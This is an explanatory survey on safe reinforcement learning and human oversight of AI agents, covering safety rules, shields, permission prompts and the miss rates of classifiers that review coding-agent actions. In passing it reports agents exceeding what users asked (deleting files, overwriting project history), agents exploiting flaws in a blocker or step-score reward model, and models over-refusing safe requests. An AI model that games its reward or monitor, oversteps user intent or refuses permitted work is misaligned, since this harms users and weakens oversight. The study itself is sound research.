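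In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of −K for every unsafe action. If K is more than twice the number of steps in a run times the largest personal reward per step, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. For 1,000 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 2,000. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons then also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

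But the model also learns the kitchen preference. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model reproduces that group's ranking exactly. Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task, such as cleaning the bedroom, pulls the robot back towards the kitchen.

Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their system groups comparisons by the person who made them, infers what each person wants and learns a matching set of skills. A second policy then picks a skill at each step to earn the most reward on the new task. Since everyone objected to the stairs, every skill should avoid them. The safety guarantee requires each skill to be optimal, and the bound on unsafe actions grows as the skills get worse.

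In six simulated tasks, two versions of Lin and Brown's method reduced unsafe behaviour by 97 and 98 percent compared with agents that considered only the task reward. They earned 93 and 92 percent as much as an algorithm with the true safety signal. Mixing the learned and task rewards with equal weight reduced unsafe behaviour by 95 percent but earned only 82 percent as much as that algorithm. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the method's average results barely changed, while reward mixing did clearly worse.

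The comparisons came from known reward functions, not from people. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, safety got worse but the task reward hardly changed. Someone who measured only how much floor the robot had cleaned could therefore miss the problem.

### Staying within the limit while people answer

An agent may cause harm while it is still collecting feedback. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines comparisons with yes-or-no verdicts on single runs, and proves that training converges towards the best policy within the safety limit. But the method adjusts its penalty in response to violations, so policies can break the limit during training.

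The method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called ZO-LBPG, is designed to prevent this. In each round, it works as follows:

1. Several evaluators say whether each of a batch of runs is acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive answers into a margin, the run's distance from the limit. In the logistic model, 73 percent approval means a margin of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
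2. The agent tries small random changes to its policy, and evaluators compare the new runs with the old ones. Each pair uses the same random numbers, so that chance plays less of a role in the difference.
3. The algorithm changes the policy in the direction that appears to improve it. A correction that grows as the margin shrinks steers the policy away from the limit, and no update may use up more than half of the remaining margin.

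This keeps both the main policies and the trial changes within the limit with high probability. The designer has to start with a policy known to be safe by some margin. The formula connecting evaluators' answers to the actual amount of harm must also be correct, which is a strong assumption about people.

To guarantee a reward within roughly ε of the best, the algorithm needs a number of runs that grows with 1/ε⁶ and a number of human answers that grows with 1/ε⁸, ignoring smaller terms. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of answers by 256. The growth is this steep because the algorithm divides by the margin, so it has to estimate the margin to a precision of about ε². This takes about 1/ε⁴ runs in each of 1/ε² rounds, and each run needs about 1/ε² evaluators because the feedback is only yes or no.

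In an artificial environment with only 18 state-action pairs, a training run works out at about 41 million simulated answers in the smaller of two experimental settings. ZO-LBPG never broke a limit there. The primal-dual method came closer to the best possible reward, but 69 percent of its policies broke a limit. The same trade-off appeared in a test with a language model, where simulated evaluators again supplied the answers. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without breaking the limit. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies were over the limit.

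### Labels from people

Among these methods, only PreSa has been tested on a control task with real human feedback. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* introduces PreSa, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent causes no accidents during training. People say which of two segments does the task better and whether each one is safe.

PreSa uses these answers to adjust the policy directly, without learning a cost function. It makes the actions in preferred segments more probable. A constraint also requires the policy to give safe segments a higher probability than a reference policy does, and unsafe segments a lower one. Doing without a learned cost function avoids passing its errors on to the policy, but credit assignment remains difficult because an "unsafe" label counts against every action in the segment, including harmless ones, unless safe segments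 elsewhere offset this.

In simulated driving with human feedback, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than a method that used only preferences. It also did better than one that learned separate reward and cost models.

Real evaluators can also overlook unsafe actions, but RLSF can tolerate some misses. If an evaluator misses an unsafe action in 20 percent of the segments that contain it, p for that action is at most 0.2, and RLSF still classes it as unsafe. The classification changes only if the evaluator misses the action more than half the time. An evaluator is unlikely to miss a fall downstairs that often, but could quite possibly miss a brief scrape in a 1,000-step recording.

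## Giving rules that cover many states

After watching a robot vacuum reach one staircase, its owner can give a general rule, such as "If the floor drops away ahead, don't roll forward." The rule's verdict applies to every state that meets its condition, regardless of the staircase, the lighting or the objects on the landing, so the owner doesn't have to label each of those states separately.

But a rule requires more than a label does. The system needs a feature that the owner can use to state the condition, such as a sensor reading of the drop. The owner also has to know where the condition begins and ends, whereas labelling only requires them to recognise danger when they see it.

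### Storing advice, then widening it

In Bignold and colleagues' method, the agent stores each piece of advice for the state in which it was given, and can also accept rules that cover many states. They tested both features with simulated users, programs that give advice with a set accuracy and availability. The table shows how often these users gave advice in each Mountain Car experiment.

| Simulated user | Agent discards advice | Agent stores advice |
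|---|---|---|
| Judges actions, always right and always available | 58,355 | 668 |
| Judges actions, as accurate and available as real people | 486,503 | 117 |
| Recommends actions, always right and always available | 54,083 | 253 |
| Recommends actions, as accurate and available as real people | 134,590 | 255 |

If the system stores the user's feedback, the user judges each of the 1,200 state-action pairs at most once. Without storage, the ideal user comments on every step, even after the agent has learned to climb the hill. A person would probably stop sooner, so the actual reduction in feedback may be smaller than the table shows.

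Rules reduce the number of interactions further. Mountain Car has 400 states, but two rules describe a good strategy for all of them:

- If the velocity is above 0, accelerate to the right.
- Otherwise, accelerate to the left.

The next table compares rules with advice on one state at a time. Some users knew the strategy for only part of the valley. In each row, the two kinds of advice led to similar performance.

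| What the user knows | Advice on single states | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, whole strategy | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car, left slope only | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, bottom of the valley only | 45 | 3 |
| Simulated car, how to avoid obstacles | 232 | 2 |

The saving depends on how many states each condition covers. It is 127-fold for the whole strategy but only 15-fold for the bottom of the valley, where the rules need an extra condition and replace fewer pieces of advice.

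Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long a person needs to write a rule. At 0.8 seconds each, 254 answers take about 3.4 minutes, so two rules save time only if a person can write each in less than about 100 seconds. The advantage of rules grows with the number of states. With 200 bins for each measurement instead of 20, Mountain Car would have 40,000 states, and the same two rules would cover them all.

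The results apply to safety labels only by analogy, because the advice was about performing well. The simulated users also had the correct rules in their programs, whereas a person who has to write a safety rule may put its boundary in the wrong place. In Mountain Car, such an error adds a few steps, but at the top of a staircase it can destroy the robot.

### Exceptions and cornerstone cases

People rarely think of every exception in advance. Bignold and colleagues therefore use ripple-down rules, a method for building a decision tree one correction at a time:

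1. The agent shows the person the current state and the action it intends to take. If a stored rule recommended that action, the agent also shows the rule's cornerstone case, which is the state that led the person to write the rule.
2. If the person disagrees, they give a better action and name a difference between the two states. This difference becomes the condition of a new rule.
3. The system adds the new rule at the end of the branch that produced the wrong answer, with the current state as its cornerstone case.

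Suppose the vacuum's owner wrote the rule about drops at the top of the stairs. The next day, the vacuum stops at a door sill with a 1-centimetre drop and doesn't cross it. The owner compares the sill with the staircase and adds an exception that rolling forward is safe if the drop is less than 2 centimetres. The owner doesn't need to know the other rules, because the exception changes the answer only for states that reach the same branch.

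The exception can still cover too much because the owner compared only two states. Another staircase may have a metal strip along its top edge, which neither of those states had. The sensor may then measure the 1-centimetre drop from the strip and miss the stairs just beyond it, in which case the exception lets the vacuum keep going.

The tree also gives only one answer per state, which hides conflicts between rules. The simulated car's tree recommends turning left if there is an obstacle on the right. Otherwise, it recommends turning right if there is an obstacle on the left. When there are obstacles on both sides, it recommends turning left, towards one of them. The user who advised on single states gave no advice in that situation.

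### Why a safety rule must not fade

Stored advice can be wrong, and an agent that always follows it cannot discover the mistake. In Mountain Car, such an agent did well for the first few episodes, but as it collected more wrong recommendations, it could no longer build up enough speed to leave the valley.

Bignold and colleagues solve this by making the agent rely less on advice over time. The agent follows new advice immediately, but later reuses it only 80 percent of the time, and this share falls by 5 percent with each episode. If that means five percentage points, the agent stops using stored advice after 16 episodes. By then it should have learned from experience which recommendations were good. Even with the realistic judge, whose judgements were wrong more than half the time, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

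Fading would be unacceptable for a safety rule because a danger such as a steep staircase is the same in the seventeenth episode as in the first. Even at the start, the agent would ignore the rule one time in five. At that rate, it would have an 89 percent chance of ignoring the rule at least once in ten visits to the stairs, though it might still choose a safe action.

An agent that obeys the rule also doesn't learn why the rule exists. In Mountain Car, the agent starts with an estimated value of 0 for every action and receives −1 for each step, so actions it has never tried look better than those it has tried. If a safety rule blocked an action and then faded, that action would be among the first the agent tried afterward.

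A wrong safety rule also needs correcting, but someone has to look at the mistake and add an exception. Until then, the robot may clean less of the floor than it could.

### Rules that override the agent's choice

A safety rule can act as a filter on the agent's actions, much like the blocker of Saunders and colleagues but without a human overseer or a network trained on labels. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, write such rules in terms of where objects are relative to the agent. For a game in which the player crosses a busy road, one rule is

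close(agent, car) and north(agent, car) → not up.

Before each action, the system lists the relations that hold near the agent and checks the action against the rules. If the action breaks a rule, the system replaces it with a random action that breaks none. One version checks only the random actions the agent takes to explore, while the other, full guidance, checks every action during training.

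The table shows the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 episodes.

| Game | No rules | Rules for exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The rules reduced deaths or collisions in all five games, and agents with rules learned faster. In a version of Crossroad without a collision penalty, adding a penalty of −1 worked less well than the rules. However, Nikonova and colleagues deliberately chose games in which avoiding danger also helps the player score. In a task where the dangerous route is faster, the same rules might lower the reward.

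The agents still died in some games, because the rules cover only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can obey every rule while walking into a corridor that ghosts then close off at both ends. If every available action breaks a rule, the system picks one at random. A rule to avoid every ghost is safe, but it needs an exception because the player can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points.

### Shielding

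Looking further ahead requires a model of what can happen after each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such a model to compute a shield, a program that blocks every action from which the environment could force a violation later.

Their simplest example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

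G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. A matching formula applies to a valve that has just opened.

The designer also supplies a coarse model of the tank, called an abstraction, which contains the possible flow rates. A program combines the formulas and the abstraction into a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment responds in any way the abstraction allows. The program then finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, however the environment responds. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent within these states.

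The tank's game has 602 states, but the result is easy to check by hand. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again. The level may reach 99 litres but not 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield allows it only at 4 litres or more. A person who labelled immediate safety would approve opening the valve at 95 litres, because nothing overflows in the next second.

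Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, a robot in a grid world, a simulated car and the submarine game Seaquest. No shielded agent broke its safety rules, and all did their tasks at least as well as unshielded agents. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most about two seconds.

The computation can also reveal conflicts between rules before the agent acts. If the tank held only 5 litres, opening the valve could always make it overflow, and leaving the valve closed could let it run dry. The agent could not be sure of winning the game, so no shield could exist. The designer would have to change a rule or buy a larger tank.

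### What must be known for the guarantee to hold

The guarantee covers only violations of the formulas, so the designer has to write down everything that counts as unsafe. The abstraction must include everything the real environment can do, although it may also include things that never happen. The shield also needs accurate measurements, and the agent has to start in a state from which it can stay safe.

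If the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level can reach 102. Worse, the game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action once it detects such behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main drawback of their method to be that it needs an approximate model of when actions are unsafe, but they also consider this unavoidable.

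When the environment is a program, software can generate the model from its source code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, including one with slippery ground beside lava. A single command generates the model, and the software then calculates the risk of every state-action pair. The user gives no labels and gets a complete table, which no person could fill in for a large environment. This method needs source code, which a real house doesn't have.

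Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the model from samples instead. For every state-action pair, they try the action many times in a simulator and calculate a range for the probability of each outcome. They then build the shield using the worst probabilities within these ranges. If an action never causes a fall in 10 trials, the chance of a fall could be as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. After 20,000 trials without a fall, the upper limit is 0.02 percent. Their method needs wider ranges than these, because all the ranges have to be correct at once.

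When there were too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety target. Given enough samples, the shields met the target in all the tests, and the agents' reward approached that of agents with an exact model. Shields that used only the single most likely estimate often missed the target when there were few samples.

The method needs no human labels, but the number of trials grows with the number of state-action pairs. For the simulated car's 11,520 pairs, 20,000 trials each would total about 230 million. A simulator can run that many, but it isn't feasible to have a real robot try rolling off the stairs 20,000 times.

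### When some risk is acceptable

The water tank's rules allow no violations. In an environment with chance events, a shield this strict blocks every action that has any chance of leading to an accident, which may leave the agent with few useful actions. Designers therefore often accept a small risk. However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a nonzero limit and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

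Suppose a vacuum starts each day in the bedroom or the study, with equal probability. Each room has a shortcut that is certain to break a vase, and the owner accepts a broken vase on at most half of all days. The vacuum may therefore take the shortcut in either room, but not in both. If the shield allows both shortcuts, the vacuum can break a vase every day. If the shield blocks the bedroom shortcut, it interferes with a policy that takes only that shortcut and stays within the limit.

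A person labelling single actions would have the same problem, because the right label for the bedroom shortcut depends on what the vacuum does on days it starts in the study.

A common type of probabilistic shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest alternative. According to Heck and colleagues, this does not guarantee a limit on total risk, because several slightly risky choices can add up. Their own shields guarantee that limit. These shields allow some of the acceptable policies and block the rest, and can become more permissive as they process more records of the agent's behaviour.

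### Rules from safety manuals

Many workplaces already have written safety rules, so people could work on translating those. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes turning each written rule into a cost function. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns laboratory rules into checks that run before each action of a simulated robot.

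One of their rules, for hydrochloric acid, is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A language model converts it into a fixed set of fields: the type of rule, the two substances, the actions concerned (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to check, the severity and the response. If the robot is about to pour one substance into a container that holds the other, the system blocks the action.

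Yang and colleagues trained the translator on 203 rules and their paraphrases. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8 percent with the trained translator, compared with 39.5 percent with the same language model without this training.

| How the system got its checks | Dangers caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained translator | 41 | 7 |
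| Correct translations written by people | 54 | 4 |

Even with correct translations, the system missed 16 dangers because its fields could not express them. For example, it had no check for the heat released by a chemical reaction.

The written rules also provided only part of the protection. In a pouring task designed to provoke mistakes, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, while the component that limits the robot's speed and position cut them to 0.9 on its own.

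### Correcting rules with labels

Rules can also be combined with labels. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and uses human labels to find mistakes in them. People label each whole run as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to identify the action at fault.

The system narrows a rule after a false alarm and adds one after a missed danger. Suppose a rule for a programming agent blocks commands that delete files. If people label the deletion of temporary files as safe, the system adds an exception for those files. If the agent then deletes important files with a command the rule doesn't cover, the system adds another rule.

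To find these changes, the system looks for the simplest combination of conditions that holds in the missed dangerous runs but not in the false alarms. It then tests each proposed change on all the labelled training runs. This can catch an overly broad exception, such as the one for door sills, but only if those runs include a staircase with a metal strip.

| Agents | Expert rules: dangerous runs missed | Expert rules: false alarms | Revised rules: dangerous runs missed | Revised rules: false alarms |
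|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agents | 1 of 38 | 31 | 0 of 38 | 2 |
| Simulated household robots | 35 of 52 | 0 | 3 of 52 | 4 |

The experts' rules were much too broad for the programming agents and much too narrow for the household robots, and the labels corrected both problems. The result for the robots may be too optimistic, because it seems to include runs that the system used to revise the rules. Ma and colleagues describe a separate test set, but their results cover all 52 dangerous runs in the household dataset.

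The system can only combine conditions that programmers have defined, 16 to 24 for each type of agent. For the household robots, these include being near a danger zone, carrying liquid and handling something fragile. If a danger depends on whether a child is in the room and no condition describes that, more labels cannot produce the right rule.

### Pixels without named features

All of these methods need someone or something to name the relevant features. Nikonova and colleagues read the positions of cars and ghosts from the game's memory. The agent in Seaquest received only the screen image, but its shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers from the game's internal state. In the simulated laboratory, the system always has access to the contents of each container.

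If a robot vacuum has only a camera, its owner can still state the rule about drops, but the robot needs a classifier trained on labelled images to recognise them. The rule fails whenever the classifier misses a staircase. Writing rules can still save work, because one good stair detector can be used for every rule about stairs and on every robot with the same camera.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* does not use named features. Its network learns from people's answers about pairs of clips, so nobody has to define a feature such as grass. The method also accepts several safety reasons with different weights, so hitting another car can count for more than leaving the road. However, emphasising one danger can make the agent worse at avoiding another or at driving.

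The person has to give the reason again for each new pair of clips because the system doesn't store it as a rule. If the network later treats a green road as grass, there is no list of rules where someone could add an exception.

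## Step-by-step labels for language models and software agents

Text poses the same difficulty as pixels, because nobody can list in advance every feature that makes it harmful. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives the probability of each possible token.

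A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but so many are sensible that a model rarely writes the same long passage twice. As with camera images, a stored label therefore helps only if a trained model can generalize from it to other texts.

Single tokens are also hard to judge, because a labeler can't tell whether the word "delete" is safe without knowing what comes after it. People therefore label larger actions, such as one step of a calculation or one tool call (a request to run another program). A 1,000-token solution with ten steps then needs ten labels instead of 1,000, but the number of possible states stays the same.

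### Marking every step of a solution

Probably the largest effort to have people label single actions was in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024), people checked solutions that a version of the language model GPT-4 had written. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The labels record correctness rather than safety, so a correct step in a recipe for poison would count as positive.

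The labellers first had to mark 30 test problems and agree with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, the researchers had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. At 0.8 seconds per label, the speed from Pong, the full 1,085,590 labels would take about 240 hours, but few people can check a step of algebra that fast. At 30 seconds per step, they would take about 9,000 hours.

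Mistakes are at least common in mathematics. About 27 percent of the labelled steps were not correct, whereas only 0.6 percent of the Pong observations were catastrophic. The researchers raised the share of useful examples further by showing labellers mostly solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model instead of human labellers, they estimated that this selection made each label 2.6 times as useful.

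The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. It scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, as RLSF does for a segment of robot behaviour. They compared it with an outcome reward model, trained only on whether the final answer is right. GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The process model selected a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome model and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

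The two reward models had different training data, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that step labels are better. But step labels also did better in the smaller experiment, where the data were identical. The process model also did better (72.9 percent against 63.8) on recent school and competition exams, including physics and chemistry, so the labels generalised somewhat beyond the problems people had marked. Lightman and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 against the reward model, so they didn't test whether GPT-4 would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

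Marking steps may take little more work than judging the whole solution. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for the first mistake anyway, and marking it takes only a moment.

### What has replaced the human labeller

Step labels can be produced more cheaply in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method called Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model continues a partial solution many times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed after the third step but only 2 of 16 after the fourth, the fourth step is probably a mistake.

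These labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, just as the right label for rolling onto the landing depends on whether the robot usually turns back. A capable model may recover from a bad step, and the step is then labelled as good. Producing safety labels this way would also require a program that can recognise a harmful ending and a place to run the continuations where they can't do damage.

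Other methods have a model judge the step directly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic data to extend step labels to several subjects, gives written criteria for good, acceptable and bad steps. A step counts as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if it is correct. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which also identifies the error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. The paper's own method replaces the learned checker with programmed checks on each step's inputs and outputs.

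The replacements have limits that more labels may not remove. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models usually fail to generalise to mathematics harder than their training problems. They also did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against step scores can exploit their flaws, as the Road Runner agents exploited flaws in the blocker.

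Most of this work also remains in areas where logic can determine whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* adds a check that each step agrees with the documents a model has looked up, and *BioPRM* (2026) judges the steps of biological laboratory protocols. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for a software agent, and researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. This is a poor way to identify harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's database, because the agent may have to cause the damage before the action is labeled as harmful.

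### Approving each action of a software agent

A programming agent makes tool calls on its user's computer, such as editing a file or running a command. It usually stops before a risky call so that the user can approve or reject it. Saunders and colleagues tested the same scheme on Atari games, but a programming agent waits for the answer, so slow reactions do no harm, although an inattentive user can still approve a harmful call.

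Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Most of the commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents, so they are willing to object sometimes, but a plan may also give them more to disagree with.

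The best evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with a classifier.

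Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some actions without close review.

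Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

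Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks the same whether the script installs a program or erases a disk.

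Approvals are unreliable as training labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust. A classifier trained on such approvals would learn to allow the actions people approved for those reasons, whether or not they were safe.

### Standing rules that still ask

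People can set rules in advance to avoid answering every prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only those that a language model flagged as doubtful, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things.

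| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the system brought back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. An "ask" rule doesn't save labels, because a person still has to judge each action it covers.

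The people who approved every action caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. It probably helped that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The two tasks also differed in what counted as a mistake. In this group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people may have welcomed. The comparison with the rule-writing group is also weakened because Yan recruited some of that group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

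### When a classifier approves instead

Developers now let a model make most of these decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files go ahead without a check. For the rest, a classifier compares the action with more than twenty written rules against behavior such as mass deletion, sending data outside the company or disabling security logs. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user asked for the action. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions to decide whether to block them.

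The first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

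OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped for the user after the other 3, so it interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720.

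The published miss rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of going too far | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, later version | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of going too far | 9.7% |

These are the developers' own figures. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from the technology outlet Machine Heart, reports a much worse figure, a miss rate of 81 percent on 128 deliberately ambiguous test cases. Such cases are probably rarer in ordinary work, but a user's judgement would be most valuable in them.

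In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the first version, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. The same command can be safe after one conversation and unsafe after another, so the label depends on the whole text so far, and the classifier has to interpret all of it.

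The classifier was much better than the average tester at blocking dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that it allowed. The company acknowledges that the classifier may be worse than someone who reads every command carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Turning small judgements into a reward

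Models can also apply written rules during training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this approach to teach OpenAI's chatbots when and how to refuse requests. They split the desired behaviour into propositions, statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content".

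The method works as follows:

1. For each proposition, a language model called the grader reads the request and the answer, and estimates the probability φᵢ that the proposition is true.
2. Rules say which combinations of propositions are best for each kind of request. A request for bomb instructions calls for a brief refusal without a lecture, while a question about baseball calls for an answer.
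3. The system adds the weighted probabilities to the score R from an ordinary reward model, which measures only helpfulness:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

4. A program chooses the weights w so that better answers score higher than worse ones by at least 1 point, as far as possible. It learns them from artificial examples of good and bad answers.

Suppose an answer that explains how to build a bomb scores 2.0 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 1.5, and the weights are 1 for "refuses" and −3 for "contains disallowed content". If the grader gives the bomb answer probabilities of 0.02 and 0.97 respectively, its total is 2.0 + 0.02 − 2.91 = −0.89. If the grader gives the refusal 0.98 and 0.01, its total is much higher, at 1.5 + 0.98 − 0.03 = 2.45.

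People labelled only 518 answers, and the researchers used those labels to improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on roughly 27,000 human ratings, covering four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. Team members then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. The F1 score in the table combines the first two columns.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
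|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules give the best balance only if refusing a harmless question is as bad as giving a dangerous answer. Someone who cared mainly about preventing harm would choose the model trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, that model produced unsafe content 0.2 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for the rule-trained model, according to the researchers' own grader. An outside classifier measured 1.2 percent and 4.8 percent.

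The first model trained on the ratings refused every safe request in the test. The raters had rarely included a refusal among their answers to safe requests, so the data held three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. This imbalance was not visible in any single label, and Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals by hand to correct it. A rule-based grader instead penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the model produces one during training.

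### The grader's errors in place of the labeller's

Whether this works depends on the grader. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 human-labelled answers. Average accuracy across all propositions was 44, 68, 75 and 94 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest was right 99.6 percent of the time about threats but only 83 percent of the time about whether an answer fully met the request. Models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

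One human rater may be tired or misread an instruction, but other raters will partly cancel out the error, whereas a language model used as a grader tends to repeat its error in every similar case. The model in training can then exploit that consistent error. Mu and colleagues also warn that moving the judgement from people to a language model can magnify the language model's biases.

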